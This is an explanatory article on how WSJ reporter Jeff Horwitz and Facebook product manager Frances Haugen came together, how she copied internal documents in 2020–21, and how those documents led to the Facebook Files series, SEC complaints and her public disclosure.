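# Jeff Horwitz and Frances Haugen, the reporter and source behind the Facebook Files

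## Who were Horwitz and Haugen, and how did they come into contact?

The Facebook Files were a series of articles that The Wall Street Journal began publishing on 13 September 2021, about problems that Facebook's staff had studied and the company had largely kept to itself. The series was based mostly on more than 20,000 pages of internal documents. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied the documents and gave them to Jeff Horwitz, who covered the company for the Journal. Haugen and Horwitz had first met in December 2020.

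### The reporter

Before covering Facebook, Horwitz spent four years as an investigative reporter at the Associated Press, examining financial records on matters such as insurance claims at Mar-a-Lago and Paul Manafort's deals in Ukraine. He came to doubt that this work mattered. He told Justin Hendrix (2023), in *Broken Code: A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz*, that stories either circulated within one partisan echo chamber or went unnoticed. Social media seemed to determine which stories spread, and Horwitz did not understand how. The Journal gave him the Facebook beat although he had never covered technology, and he spent his first year on basic questions, such as what Russian operatives had done on the platform and whether it had made any difference.

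The company's press office was friendly but not very helpful. In the opening of *Broken Code*, his later book about Facebook, Horwitz (2023) describes nearly 400 press officers, none of whom wanted to tell him how the "People You May Know" feature worked or what made a controversial post go viral. So he sought out former employees. One was Dylan Moses, who had worked on hate speech and terrorism in Facebook's trust and safety team. According to Harvard Magazine (2024), Moses began talking with Horwitz in 2019, soon after quitting.

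The former employees told Horwitz that Facebook's automated enforcement could not do what the company advertised, that its efforts to engineer growth had ended up rewarding political zealots, and that the company knew far more about the bad effects of social media than it admitted. But they could offer little proof, because their work had stayed on Facebook's systems when they left.

Horwitz therefore tried to reach current employees. He sent them hundreds of notes that, by his own account, essentially asked how a company with so much influence over billions of people worked, and why it so often seemed to work badly. Other reporters were doing much the same, and occasionally one obtained a stray document.

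### The product manager

Haugen had spent most of her career on ranking systems, the software that decides what a user sees and in what order. She studied engineering in the first class at Olin College in Massachusetts, then worked on the quality of search results at Google. In WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023), she explained the change she was proudest of by comparing Google's index to a library with limited shelf space. Google had been keeping whole books, and she found a way to keep only the pages worth having, which made room for more languages. She later earned an MBA at Harvard, returned to Google, and then worked on algorithms at Yelp and Pinterest.

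Haugen joined Facebook for a personal reason. In 2014 a long-undetected blood clot put her in hospital for more than a month, and she hired a friend to help her through the recovery. In the months before the 2016 election, the friend began to believe online conspiracy theories, and she could not talk him out of them. When a Facebook recruiter contacted her in 2018, she answered, flippantly by her own account, that she would only work on misinformation. Facebook had such a job, and she started in June 2019.

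Haugen's job at Facebook was to work on "civic misinformation". Facebook paid outside journalists to fact-check popular stories, but mainly in the United States and Western Europe. Most countries had no fact-checkers, and Haugen said those in India might check a couple of hundred stories a month. Her team was supposed to deal with false stories wherever the fact-checkers could not. But Facebook counted a story as false only after a fact-checker had said so, so the team could not measure whether it had reduced misinformation. The colleague assigned to mentor her therefore told her that she shouldn't be working in the area.

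Haugen's confidence lasted about two months, according to TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen's Decision to Take on Facebook*. The team consisted entirely of new hires and lacked the data scientists she thought it needed. When she told an engineering manager that this was the wrong team for the work, he told her not to be so negative. The company soon moved the whole team from misinformation abroad to the 2020 US election.

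An early project gave Haugen a more concrete reason for doubt. After the killings of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar, Facebook had set up an inbox through which groups such as Human Rights Watch could warn a specialist of trouble and get an answer within 24 hours. Haugen's team took on upgrading it. They found that Facebook had promised to build the inbox but had not promised to maintain it, and that just bringing it into line with the company's other systems would take six months. Facebook disputes the general charge of neglect, and told TIME that it spends $5 billion a year on safety and has dedicated teams for countries at risk.

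Horwitz calls Haugen a mid-level product manager. *BOOK REVIEW* (Wunsch, 2025), a review of her memoir *The Power of One*, describes her as a lead product manager on the misinformation team. Facebook's spokeswoman Lena Pietsch stressed how little authority the post carried. According to her statement in The Nation Thailand's *The education of Frances Haugen*, Haugen had no direct reports, spent less than two years at the company and never attended a decision meeting with top executives. These accounts don't really conflict, since a product manager can lead a product without managing anyone, but they do mean that Haugen did not witness decisions at the top. She could offer an expert's reading of how the ranking worked and access to what colleagues had written down.

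### Integrity work and the Civic team

Facebook called studying and reducing the harm done through its platforms "integrity work". Horwitz lists intelligence analysts, economists and anthropologists among the people doing it, as well as engineers and data scientists. Besides deciding which posts to delete, part of their job was to understand how Facebook's design changed the way users behaved. They posted their research, presentations and memos on Workplace, the company's internal social network, where most employees could open them. A product manager working on elections could therefore read what researchers at Instagram had found, and Workplace later became Haugen's main source of documents.

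Facebook's Civic Integrity team dealt with elections and political harm. It was originally called Civic Engagement. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, mentioned at a staff meeting in 2015 that the company ought to have a team for civic engagement, and Facebook hired Samidh Chakrabarti, who had run Google's elections work, to lead it. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and the scandals over Russian interference and the data firm Cambridge Analytica, Facebook hired many more integrity staff, and the civic team shifted its focus from voter turnout to political harm.

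TIME reported that Chakrabarti asked his staff to take an oath to put the public good before Facebook's private interest. The team was not always welcome at the company. In autumn 2019 it charted how ready Facebook was for foreseeable problems in the coming election, and the results were so bad that the chart used two shades of red. Horwitz told Hendrix that after the networks called the 2020 election, Zuckerberg ordered the company to stop even studying the groups that were trying to discredit the result.

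On 2 December 2020, Facebook broke up the team and moved its members into Central Integrity, a larger organisation under the vice president Guy Rosen. Alex Heath of The Information saw the internal memos announcing the change. Chakrabarti was going on leave and was expected to look for another role afterwards. Heath reported that the team had roughly 300 people, while the Journal put the number at about 200.

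Facebook denies that it dissolved Civic Integrity and says it spread the team's members across the company to amplify their influence. Both sides agree about where the members went, but they dispute what the move meant. Civic Integrity lost its leader and stopped existing as a separate team, so it was dissolved in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever its former members went on to achieve.

Haugen took it as a signal about the whole company. She argued two years later that large organisations change by choosing a vanguard and having the leadership protect it, so that everyone else can see where the organisation is heading. At the time, Facebook had just withdrawn that protection. She credited her MBA with letting her see this quickly, and concluded that "we need help from outside". She was also better prepared than many whistleblowers, because she had spent months of the pandemic at her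 parents' home in Iowa, talking over what she was learning at work with her mother, an Episcopal priest.

### The first messages

Horwitz had already messaged Haugen around the election, using what he called "the old LinkedIn spamming approach to source building", CNN's Brian Stelter reported in *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for 'The Facebook Files'* (2021). The approach is to message dozens of a company's employees and hope that one or two reply. Nobody replied for a month. Then Horwitz heard from Haugen on the day Facebook broke up the civic team.

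The Journal's profile of Haugen, published on 3 October 2021, adds that she sent Horwitz an encrypted text that evening and asked him to prove who he was. In his book, Horwitz writes that she responded to one of his LinkedIn messages. Probably both accounts are right, and they moved from a brief exchange on LinkedIn to a safer channel. She told him that people needed to understand what was going on at Facebook, and that she had been taking notes that might help explain it. So she had begun keeping some kind of record before she spoke to him.

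Haugen had professional reasons to be cautious about Horwitz's identity. Before she took the Facebook job, she had asked friends who were senior security consultants what she should worry about. They told her to assume that all her devices, including personal ones, were compromised, because anyone working on civic misinformation would interest China, Russia, Iran and Turkey. By the time she was writing to Horwitz, she was working on counterespionage alongside former FBI agents. With every message, she wondered whether someone was listening, and she worried that a foreign government might tip off Facebook just to cause chaos there.

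Horwitz and Haugen have not always described their first contact in the same way. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year On* (Hendrix, 2022) is a transcript of their first joint public appearance since the series, on stage in Miami in late 2022. Haugen said several times there that she had "reached out" to Horwitz on the day Civic Integrity ended, but a few minutes later she corrected herself: "You reached out to me, it's true."

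Haugen's concession settles that Horwitz wrote first. The CNN interview, the Journal's profile and the book all say so too, but all three come from Horwitz or his newspaper and could not count for much against a flat denial from her. Her first version is still partly right, because she decided when the two began talking. Horwitz had written to a great many people, with no idea that she would be different, and she didn't answer his message until she had a reason to.

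### The walk and the audition

Haugen did not want to say more on LinkedIn or by phone, so they met that weekend (which would be 5 or 6 December) on a hiking trail in the Oakland hills, near the Chabot Space & Science Center. They walked about a quarter of a mile through the redwoods and then left the path to talk.

Haugen struck Horwitz as an unusual source from the start. She told him that Facebook eroded trust in public health, favoured authoritarian demagogues and treated its users as a resource to exploit, and that it was pushing into poor and remote markets where she thought harm was almost certain. She said she might have to help make the company's flaws public because it was not dealing with them. She did not yet have a plan. Horwitz told Stelter that he had "no idea at the time" that she would do something so substantial and methodical, and Haugen did not then expect to testify before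 Congress.

Each of them also used the walk to work out what the other wanted. Haugen suggested the code name "Sean" for herself, in tribute to a friend who had recently died, and Horwitz began describing his source to his editors by that name.

Haugen told the New York Times columnist Ben Smith that she "auditioned Jeff for a while" (October 2021, reprinted in the Deccan Herald). Horwitz said she "vetted the hell out of me". Her vetting consisted of the identity check, a look into his background, the conversation on the trail and a reading of his earlier work. She had read some of that work, the Journal's coverage of Facebook in India, before they spoke, but had not connected it with his name.

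Horwitz's reporting on India mattered more to Haugen than anything else on his record. He had written about Facebook's part in spreading violent Hindu nationalism. Haugen had become worried about India within two weeks of joining Facebook, after reading research on people there who were new to the internet and did not consider that something they read online might be false. She took Horwitz's reporting as evidence that he already cared about people in fragile places, and said in Miami that she would not otherwise have been willing to talk to him. She had given Smith the same reason a year earlier, and it fits what she had been working on since 2019, so she probably did not make it up later to flatter him on stage.

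Haugen was also drawn to Horwitz because she found him thoughtful, thought he would support her as a person as well as a source, and judged him "less sensationalistic than other choices I could have made". The remark implies that she had alternatives, but not that she tried them. When Horwitz asked her in Miami who she had spoken to before him, she talked about the end of Civic Integrity and did not answer. The newspaper also appealed to her. Wunsch notes from Haugen's memoir that she was pleased to have a paper with a pro-business, right-wing reputation investigating Facebook.

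Even after she accepted Horwitz, Haugen was not an easy source. Facebook had given her a new boss, and she spent months re-establishing her credibility in another part of the company. For stretches of that first winter, she stopped replying to him. Horwitz admitted in Miami that this had frustrated him and that he had probably not appreciated how much stress she was under.

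## How were the documents gathered, and what part did Horwitz play?

Unlike most whistleblowers, Haugen began talking to a reporter before she had all her evidence, as Horwitz remarked during their Miami conversation, which Hendrix transcribed. She first spoke to him in December 2020 and stopped copying documents on 17 May 2021, so nearly all the gathering happened while they were in contact. Horwitz was asking her questions while she was still deciding what to take, so he may have influenced her selection.

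### The first winter

Haugen seems to have started small. According to Quartz's *Frances Haugen knew it was time to blow the whistle at Facebook*, she began collecting documents in late 2020, after Civic Integrity ended. She said in Miami that she understood the scope of what they were doing only after "maybe a couple of months".

Haugen said she almost abandoned the project several times because she feared someone was watching her devices. Horwitz worked through the danger with her by listing who might be watching, what they could find out and what they would do with it, which security specialists call threat modelling. Haugen did this kind of work for a living, but until then she had been assessing her own risks alone.

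Horwitz also kept reminding her why she had started. She said she "could have lost the thread" in the upheaval of that winter, and she called him an "accountability partner", an unusual role for a reporter. Deceiving colleagues she liked was also hard for her, Horwitz says in The Daily Beast's *How WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Got the Facebook Whistleblower to Talk*, a summary of a 2021 podcast.

### Puerto Rico

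Haugen moved to Puerto Rico in March 2021. She was still recovering from paralysis below the knees. Cold made the pain worse, and in San Francisco the pandemic meant she could see people only outdoors. She also had friends on the island who had invested in cryptocurrency, she told Ben Smith, whose column the Deccan Herald reprinted as *Inside the big Facebook leak*.

She planned to keep her job and work remotely, but when she tried to make the arrangement official, she learned that Facebook did not let employees live in an American or British territory. She could have kept her job by moving back to the mainland, but that meant returning to the cold. She resigned in April and kept her access for about another month while she handed over her work.

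Horwitz heard about this "out of the blue", when Haugen told him she had a week to decide. Until then the project had been open-ended. She had already invited him to the island for what he called "a little visit". He stayed on, though he said drily in Miami that he had not booked a month-long ticket. Haugen remembers him telling her they had a historic opportunity and she had three more weeks.

Haugen compared those weeks to the brief opening of the Soviet archives. She had minored in Cold War studies, and she told the Miami audience about an academic at Stanford's Hoover Institution who copied as much as possible from the archives after the Berlin Wall fell, not knowing how long they would stay open. By her account, Russia closed the best parts again after three or four years. She expected Facebook to cut off access to its documents as soon as it found out about her. This helps explain why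 she took more than the few good documents a reporter would need for one story. She wanted a record that historians could use without relying on her word.

Horwitz and Haugen also discussed how to publish the series while in Puerto Rico. In a passage of *Broken Code* reproduced in Goodreads' *Broken Code Quotes*, Horwitz recalls that they considered the merits of a slow release, with one damning article a week over several months.

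Haugen kept copying documents until her access ended on 17 May. The Journal's profile of her reported that she left a last message on the company's system: "I don't hate Facebook. I love Facebook. I want to save it." O'Leary (2021) asked Horwitz about the message in a Slate interview, *What Does Francis Haugen Want From Facebook?* Horwitz answered that Haugen did not love the product as it stood and considered it a threat to democracy and human life, but that she loved the idea that a company could carry out Facebook's stated mission of connecting people. Early on, she had told him that if her disclosures only made people angrier at Facebook, they would be "kind of a waste".

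### What she could open and how she chose

Haugen took the documents, most of them from Workplace, without having to break into anything. Facebook had more than 58,000 employees, TIME reported, and many of them could have opened the same documents. Haugen credits the company's culture of openness with making the disclosures possible, and she knows that some former colleagues blame her for ending it. Horwitz replied in Miami that employees were already complaining about the loss of openness before she did anything.

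As a result, she could read far outside her own field. Horwitz told Hendrix in 2023 that Haugen knew about civic work and foreign manipulation but "grabbed documentation of issues that arose all over the place". One document came from the team that worked to increase friend connections, where a data scientist had found that half of all friending activity came from people sending more than 100 requests a day. Another was a presentation that Instagram's leaders had given to Zuckerberg in 2014, five years before Haugen joined the company.

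To choose among so many documents, Haugen picked colleagues she admired and traced their careers through Workplace, reading their experiments, research notes and proposals, according to the Journal's profile. Following one researcher can show a problem being discovered, a fix being proposed and the fix being turned down, while searching for a topic turns up scattered findings. Many of these work histories ended in a "badge post", the farewell note that departing employees wrote to accompany a picture of their staff badge.

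Haugen had permission to open the documents, but doing so was risky because Facebook kept precise records of what each employee looked at. As a product manager working on counterespionage, she had no obvious reason to read old Instagram presentations. Horwitz said she expected to get caught "basically every morning". Once, when her internet connection failed, she assumed the company had found her. Neither of them understood why Facebook didn't notice. Haugen told Vogue she was shocked that nobody ever caught her, according to the profile reposted in DropSafe Blog's *Unfriended* (2021).

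Horwitz thinks that from this point Haugen could no longer stay anonymous. Even if Facebook missed the pattern at the time, it could check its records once the stories appeared. She could only hope to finish before anyone looked.

### How much she took

Published counts of the material range from "hundreds" of documents to 25,000 pages. Most of the confusion comes from writers using "documents" and "pages" interchangeably.

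Horwitz, who has the material, puts its length at "north of 20,000 pages". WBUR and Haugen's memoir both give 22,000 pages, but Quartz reports 22,000 documents, and Harvard Magazine refers to screenshots of more than 20,000 documents. CJR's *On the Facebook Papers media strategy* (2021) describes the Journal's source material as hundreds of internal documents. The highest figure, 25,000 pages, comes from a review of Horwitz's book in the New York Journal of Books.

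The collection most likely had about 22,000 pages, making up hundreds of documents. If there were 500 documents, they would average 44 pages each, which is plausible for slide decks and research posts with long comment threads. Harvard Magazine uses the word "screenshots", so the mistake may have come from counting each image as a document. The magazine also says that most, but not all, of the Journal's documents came from Haugen, so the larger figure may include other people's material or may just be a loose estimate.

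Haugen copied 22,000 pages, or about 130 a day if spread over the whole period from 2 December to 17 May. If she had copied everything in the last three weeks, she would have averaged more than 1,000 a day. Her pace at the end was probably somewhere in between, and it's easy to see why she expected an alarm to go off.

### What Horwitz would not ask or promise

Horwitz said he could never tell Haugen that he wanted her to do a particular thing, because the Journal would have considered it inappropriate and he would have found it "a little presumptuous". He said he also could not tell her that she would be all right.

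He kept to the second limit even when he thought she was getting bad advice. Many people warned Haugen that she would go to prison, and some compared her with Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who had leaked government secrets. Horwitz thought this was absurd, since she had no security clearance and he knew of no precedent. But he was not a lawyer, so he couldn't promise that she would not go to prison.

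The first limit reflects a distinction in American law between receiving information and helping to take it. The leading case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person had illegally intercepted a mobile phone call between two teachers' union negotiators in Pennsylvania. A local opponent of the union found the tape in his letterbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who played it on air. Federal law prohibited knowingly disclosing such a recording, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the First Amendment protected Vopper because he had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a public matter.

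Horwitz's legal position was less secure than Vopper's. Vopper never dealt with the person who made the recording, whereas Horwitz knew his source well and stayed near her while she was copying the documents. Lower courts have considered cases in which reporters were more closely involved in obtaining the material. In *Peavy v. WFAA-TV* (2000), a federal appeals court allowed claims to proceed against a Dallas television station whose reporter had advised a source who was taping a neighbour's calls. But in 2019, a federal judge in New York dismissed the Democratic National Committee's lawsuit over its stolen emails, writing that journalists may even ask for stolen documents if they take no part in the theft.

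If that judge was right, the Journal's rule was stricter than the law required, but a newspaper still has good reasons for such a rule. A company's lawyers would look first for a written request for a named document, which would help them argue that the reporter had induced an employee to break a confidentiality agreement.

Haugen's copying also may not have been a crime, unlike the interception in *Bartnicki*. On 3 June 2021, less than three weeks after she lost her access, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people do not break the main federal hacking law by misusing information they are entitled to open. Facebook could still accuse her of breaking her contract. During the weeks in Puerto Rico, neither she nor Horwitz could have known how the Court would rule.

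The ethics code of the Society of Professional Journalists, a large American association, has no rule about asking a source for documents. Under the code, journalists should be cautious about making promises and keep the ones they make, and Horwitz's refusal to reassure Haugen fits that well. They may also use secretive methods only where open ones will not produce information vital to the public. That condition seems to have been met, since Facebook's press office had spent years declining to explain how the product worked.

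The code's third provision, which calls for heightened sensitivity towards inexperienced sources, is more awkward for Horwitz. Haugen was an expert on ranking systems but not on newspapers, and she later said that technologists have a very thin understanding of how journalism works. Horwitz's impatience with her silences that first winter was a lapse in sympathy, though hardly a serious breach, and by her account he made up for it later.

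### Was he directing her?

In Miami, Horwitz told Haugen that he had obviously not been asking her to take things. He then asked whether it had felt as though he was pushing her, and added, "Because I was pushing you."

Horwitz arguably directed Haugen in all but name. He knew that she could search almost anything on Workplace. If a reporter asks someone in that position what Facebook knows about a subject, she will probably look, and she may well copy what she finds. Haugen said that his questions showed her "where the hunger was for information" and helped her focus. Telling her that she had three more weeks worked as a deadline. He also helped talk her through moments when she might have quit. On this view, the ban on naming a document is a formality, because Horwitz could get much the same result by naming a topic. The New York Journal of Books review goes further and says he "groomed"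 an insider.

In reply, one can point out that Haugen was taking notes before she ever spoke to Horwitz. She chose material by following people she admired, which suggests she wasn't working from a reporter's list. Facebook's residency rule set the end date, and Horwitz only pointed out what it meant. Her aims were also wider than the Journal's, since she wanted a historical record and cared most about countries where few of the paper's readers lived. Above all, asking questions is a reporter's job, and a ban on any question that might send a source to look something up would prevent most reporting on powerful institutions.

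In Miami, Haugen answered that the last months had been hard because she felt that the record was incomplete and knew that nobody would get another chance if she was caught. She did not say whether she had felt pushed, but she thanked Horwitz for showing her what the public needed to know. Earlier, when he asked whether his questions had made things harder, she had said no four times in a row.

The reply is more convincing about control. "Groomed" is the wrong word for a 36-year-old professional who checked the reporter's background, went silent when she liked and had her own reasons for acting. The synopsis of Sony Pictures' *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's 2026 film about the leak, makes the opposite mistake by having Haugen "enlist" Horwitz, as though he had just been waiting to help. But the case against him is right about influence. Without Horwitz, Haugen might have stopped early,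 and she would probably have copied a different set of documents. He affected how long she continued and which subjects she covered, while she decided which documents to open and copy.

That would probably keep him within the law, although no court has ruled on it. This account depends almost entirely on what the two of them have said. They were on good terms in Miami, and both had reason to say the work was done properly. Their messages from April and May 2021 would be much better evidence, particularly if they showed how specific his questions were.

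### Who carried the risk

Horwitz acknowledged that Haugen took a much greater risk than he did. He said that for him "this was all upside", and that the worst outcome was some wasted effort. Haugen could have lost her career, been sued and, as far as she knew at the time, gone to prison.

Haugen had thought about this and decided she could bear it. She believed that 10 or 20 million lives were at stake over the next two decades, mostly in countries where Facebook was effectively the internet. She said if she went to jail for ten years, she would at least sleep at night. She told Quartz that the cost was "way cheaper" for her than for most people, because illness and divorce had already taken away much of what whistleblowers fear losing, and she had recovered. She told Smith she was fine financially for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

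Horwitz acknowledged that Haugen's attitude made things easier for him. If she had been frightened of the consequences, he would have had to think harder about pushing her. Facebook executives used to warn staff at large internal events that reporters were selfish and that anyone who talked to them was "being used". Haugen rejects this as a general description of reporters, and it isn't a fair description of Horwitz either. Still, the arrangement was unequal despite her willingness, because he gained a great deal from a risk that was almost entirely hers.

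Some of Haugen's colleagues had no choice about being involved. The copies she gave Horwitz were unredacted, and he used the names in them to contact the people who had done the research. Alec Muffett, an engineer who left Facebook in 2016, three years before Haugen arrived, had written a goodbye post for his co-workers. In *My interview with Steven Levy of Wired*, Muffett recounts learning that it was among the leaked documents when Levy contacted him about an article on such "badge posts". He objected that Haugen had leaked the post against his wishes.

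## How did newspaper stories become SEC complaints and Senate testimony?

Haugen lost access to Facebook's systems on 17 May 2021, and the Journal published its first story on 13 September. During those four months, Horwitz and his colleagues worked on the series while Haugen and her lawyers prepared complaints to the SEC and a case to present to Congress. Both groups used the same documents, but nobody was in charge of both efforts.

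### The Journal's summer

Haugen had expected a much shorter wait. In the Miami conversation that Hendrix transcribed, she reminded Horwitz that he had told her the Journal would start publishing within "a month, six weeks". He didn't dispute it and admitted the paper had been very slow.

The material itself probably caused some of the delay. In KRWG's *What Leaked Internal Documents Reveal About The Damage Facebook Has Caused*, a transcript of an interview with Terry Gross, Horwitz distinguished the documents from "irate watercooler chat". But even a careful research note rarely shows who read it or what the company did next, so the reporters had to ask the people involved.

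Many former employees had kept quiet because of non-disclosure agreements, but the documents made them easier to talk to. Horwitz said in Miami that the agreements stopped deterring people once reporters could call a former employee and explain that they had already seen that person's work.

The Journal also had to ask Facebook for comment before publishing, which put Haugen at risk because the questions would show the company which documents the paper had.

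The series began with XCheck, a programme that shielded celebrities, politicians and other prominent users from Facebook's normal enforcement. In 2019, a football star's video showing a woman's nude photographs stayed up for 36 hours and drew 56 million views. Another story reported internal research on Instagram and teenage girls, including the line "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls." The Journal also examined a 2018 change to how the news feed ranked posts, which favoured those that drew comments and reshares. Facebook called these "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, but its researchers found that the change rewarded anger. A further story described human traffickers and drug cartels using the platform in developing countries. Horwitz told Gross that Facebook had known about trafficking for years and acted aggressively only when Apple threatened in 2019 to remove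 its apps from the App Store.

Facebook responded to the substance of some of these stories. It described XCheck as an extra check to make enforcement more accurate, and argued that any way of ranking posts has drawbacks. In a blog post, Nick Clegg, its vice president of global affairs, accused the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of inventing false motives. Horwitz replied that former employees who had done the research were publicly siding with the Journal.

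The company's best objection was that its researchers had mostly asked girls how Instagram made them feel, and such answers can't prove that the app caused the harm. In Harvard's *Exploring the dark, puzzling inner workings of Facebook*, a report of a November 2021 talk, Horwitz said Facebook was "totally correct" about this, but that the research was still the company's best understanding of reality. His answer supports the Journal's main claim, that Facebook believed one thing and told the public another, but not the stronger claim many readers took away, that the documents proved Instagram was damaging teenagers.

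### Why Haugen went to the SEC

Haugen's lawyer was John Tye, the founder of Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that had mostly represented government employees. Tye had himself blown the whistle on electronic surveillance while at the State Department. In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), he recalled that a mutual colleague had suggested Haugen get in touch, and she called him on the encrypted app Signal. His first advice was to file with the SEC. She hesitated because she did not want to be adversarial toward Facebook. Tye argued that filing would protect her against retaliation and that the SEC was among the agencies most likely to act.

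Tye gave no date for the call, but the usual date, spring 2021, fits the other evidence. The Markup wrote in October that Haugen had been working on the legal strategy for months, and Horwitz remembers that she did the legal preparation after Puerto Rico. If spring is right, she had been talking to a reporter for at least three months before she consulted the lawyers who would represent her.

The protection Tye had in mind comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which forbids employers to retaliate against people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, which is why Tye wanted Haugen to file. A related SEC rule stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. Whistleblowers can also receive 10 to 30 per cent of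 what the SEC collects in a successful case.

For Haugen, the protection had two gaps. She had already left Facebook, and the act mainly concerns retaliation at work, such as dismissal or demotion. Tye expected courts to extend it to former employees, as they had under other laws, but he could not cite a ruling on Dodd-Frank itself. The act also has no provision on giving documents to a newspaper. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court had held that a similar law did not protect two employees who leaked to the press. Tye said he feared a "frivolous" lawsuit from Facebook, but a claim that Haugen had broken her contract by giving documents to Horwitz would not obviously have been frivolous. Filing with the SEC probably protected her more in practice than in law, since any lawsuit would have looked like revenge on a whistleblower.

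### From social harm to misleading investors

Haugen's lawyers looked for places where Facebook's public statements contradicted its own research, because the SEC can punish a listed company for misleading its shareholders but not for making teenagers unhappy or spreading hatred. A law known as Section 230 shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and Gizmodo noted that the First Amendment had largely spared Facebook from costly action over misinformation, but neither protects a company that misleads its shareholders.

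They also had to show that the contradictions were "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would care about them. Just Security, a legal journal that analysed all eight complaints, explained how the complaint about children did this. If parents learned the truth, Facebook could lose users and advertising revenue. Some investors would refuse to own the shares on ethical grounds, and others would avoid them for fear of tougher regulation.

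According to 60 Minutes, the lawyers filed at least eight complaints in September 2021:

| Subject | What Facebook had said | What the complaint cited from internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Zuckerberg told Congress he did not believe the platform harmed children | 17% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made eating issues worse |
| The 2020 election and 6 January | Facebook removed content that incited violence | It acted on as little as 1% of violent speech |
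| Ethnic violence | After Myanmar, it was taking "the right corrective actions" | It lacked software to detect hate speech in Hindi and Bengali |
| XCheck | The same rules applied to everyone | It reviewed less than 10% of the content that XCheck covered |
| The 2018 ranking change | Putting friends and family first would improve well-being | Staff projected that removing the MSI model would cut misinformation by 30–50% |
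| Trafficking | It had policies and technology to prevent abuse | Its platform enabled recruitment, facilitation and exploitation |
| Size of the audience | 5–10% of monthly users were duplicate accounts | Some advertising guarantees counted accounts as if each were a different person |
| Hate speech | It found over 90% of the hate speech it removed before users reported it | It removed as little as 3–5% of all hate speech |

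The complaint about Facebook's audience had the most conventional securities argument, which did not involve social harm. An employee asked what would happen if Facebook promised an advertiser 900,000 people but reached 900,000 accounts belonging to only 800,000 people. If Facebook charged for people it had not reached, advertisers and investors had a financial grievance.

The hate speech complaint was harder to prove, because Facebook can truthfully report a high success rate while removing little hate speech. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts. Facebook removes 40, and its software finds 37 of these before anyone reports them. Facebook can then advertise a success rate of over 92 per cent, although it has removed only 4 per cent of the hate speech. After the 60 Minutes broadcast, Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity work, cited another measure. He said the "prevalence" of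 hate speech, its share of what users saw, was 0.05 per cent. The SEC would have had to decide whether a true but flattering figure had misled investors.

### What became of the complaints

Five years later, the SEC does not appear to have announced any enforcement action based on Haugen's complaints. It told 60 Minutes that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists, and it does not have to explain why it drops one. Meta told investors that it faced government investigations and requests because of a former employee's allegations. In February 2022, Whistleblower Aid filed two more complaints, about climate change and covid-19, according to The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen's lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors about covid and climate*.

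The SEC could still be investigating privately, but this is unlikely. It normally has five years to seek civil penalties, so it can no longer seek them for statements Facebook made before the first complaints, unless the company agreed to an extension. It has longer to recover profits from deliberate fraud.

State governments went further. Morris (2021) reported in *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* that some of the documents had gone to the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska. All five states were among the dozens that sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users. They relied largely on consumer protection law, which suited Haugen's material better because a state need not show that an investor lost anything.

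### Two tracks, poorly joined

In Miami, Horwitz described Haugen's dealings with the press and with lawyers as "not necessarily" a coordinated process. He recalled disputes over who would represent her and in what capacity. He prided himself on looking after sources but felt he could not help much here, because as a reporter he could not act as her advocate or even root for her.

Haugen was harsher, saying the process came "very close" to disaster. She said she had not known how to compare whistleblower lawyers, and was caught in the middle when other people stepped in to argue that she needed a different kind of support. She thought Whistleblower Aid did vital work for national security whistleblowers but was not necessarily a good fit for her.

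Her example was media training. She said she had none until five days before she filmed her 60 Minutes interview. Either the training or the filming took place two days before the Journal's first story, but her wording leaves it unclear which. But Tye said Whistleblower Aid had spent well over a quarter of a million dollars on her by early October, on legal fees, security, travel, media coaches and a team to redact documents for Congress.

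Horwitz himself worried about source protection, where some things seemed "a little weird" to him. Haugen agreed that he had seen "outlier behavior" among people around her, and said he had been right to worry and that their actions had harmed him. Apart from one incident, neither of them named anyone or explained what had happened.

60 Minutes published Haugen's SEC letters in full soon after her interview, in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Sherry (2021), a securities lawyer, called this a rare look at a process that is usually anonymous and confidential. Haugen said she never gave permission, and that the letters closely followed stories Horwitz was still planning. The letters did cover duplicate accounts, the failings of hate speech detection and anti-Muslim content in India, and the Journal did not publish its main stories on these subjects until later in October. Haugen complained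 that bloggers wrote cursory pieces about subjects she had wanted the Journal to introduce thoroughly.

It is not clear who was to blame for the release of the letters. CBS News said it got them from a congressional source, so they may have leaked after Haugen's lawyers properly passed them to Congress. But Tye also gave 60 Minutes an interview about the case, and Haugen cited the release as an example of bad behaviour by people around her. Horwitz took it lightly. He thanked her for the television coverage, since the Journal "does not do TV very well", and only then realised that she meant the letters.

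### Why Haugen gave up her anonymity

Haugen did not enjoy attention. She said she had held perhaps two birthday parties in 20 years and had eloped twice, the second time after sending out wedding invitations.

Haugen's lawyers told her it was "delusional" to think that Facebook would not expose her. The company would work out who she was as soon as reporters asked it for comment, and could then choose when to name her and how to describe her. Going public first would let her introduce herself. Tye gave The Markup another reason. He had told her that staying anonymous was reasonable, but that she could not also have a public voice on policy, and he thought this decided the matter.

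Horwitz and Haugen disagree about when she decided to go public. In Miami, he said she had "obviously" decided pretty early on. She corrected him, saying, "We didn't make that decision fully until August." He seemed surprised. Haugen is the better witness to her own decision, though the word "fully" means she may have discussed it earlier. Horwitz had believed since Puerto Rico that she could not stay hidden, so he may have remembered his own conclusion as hers.

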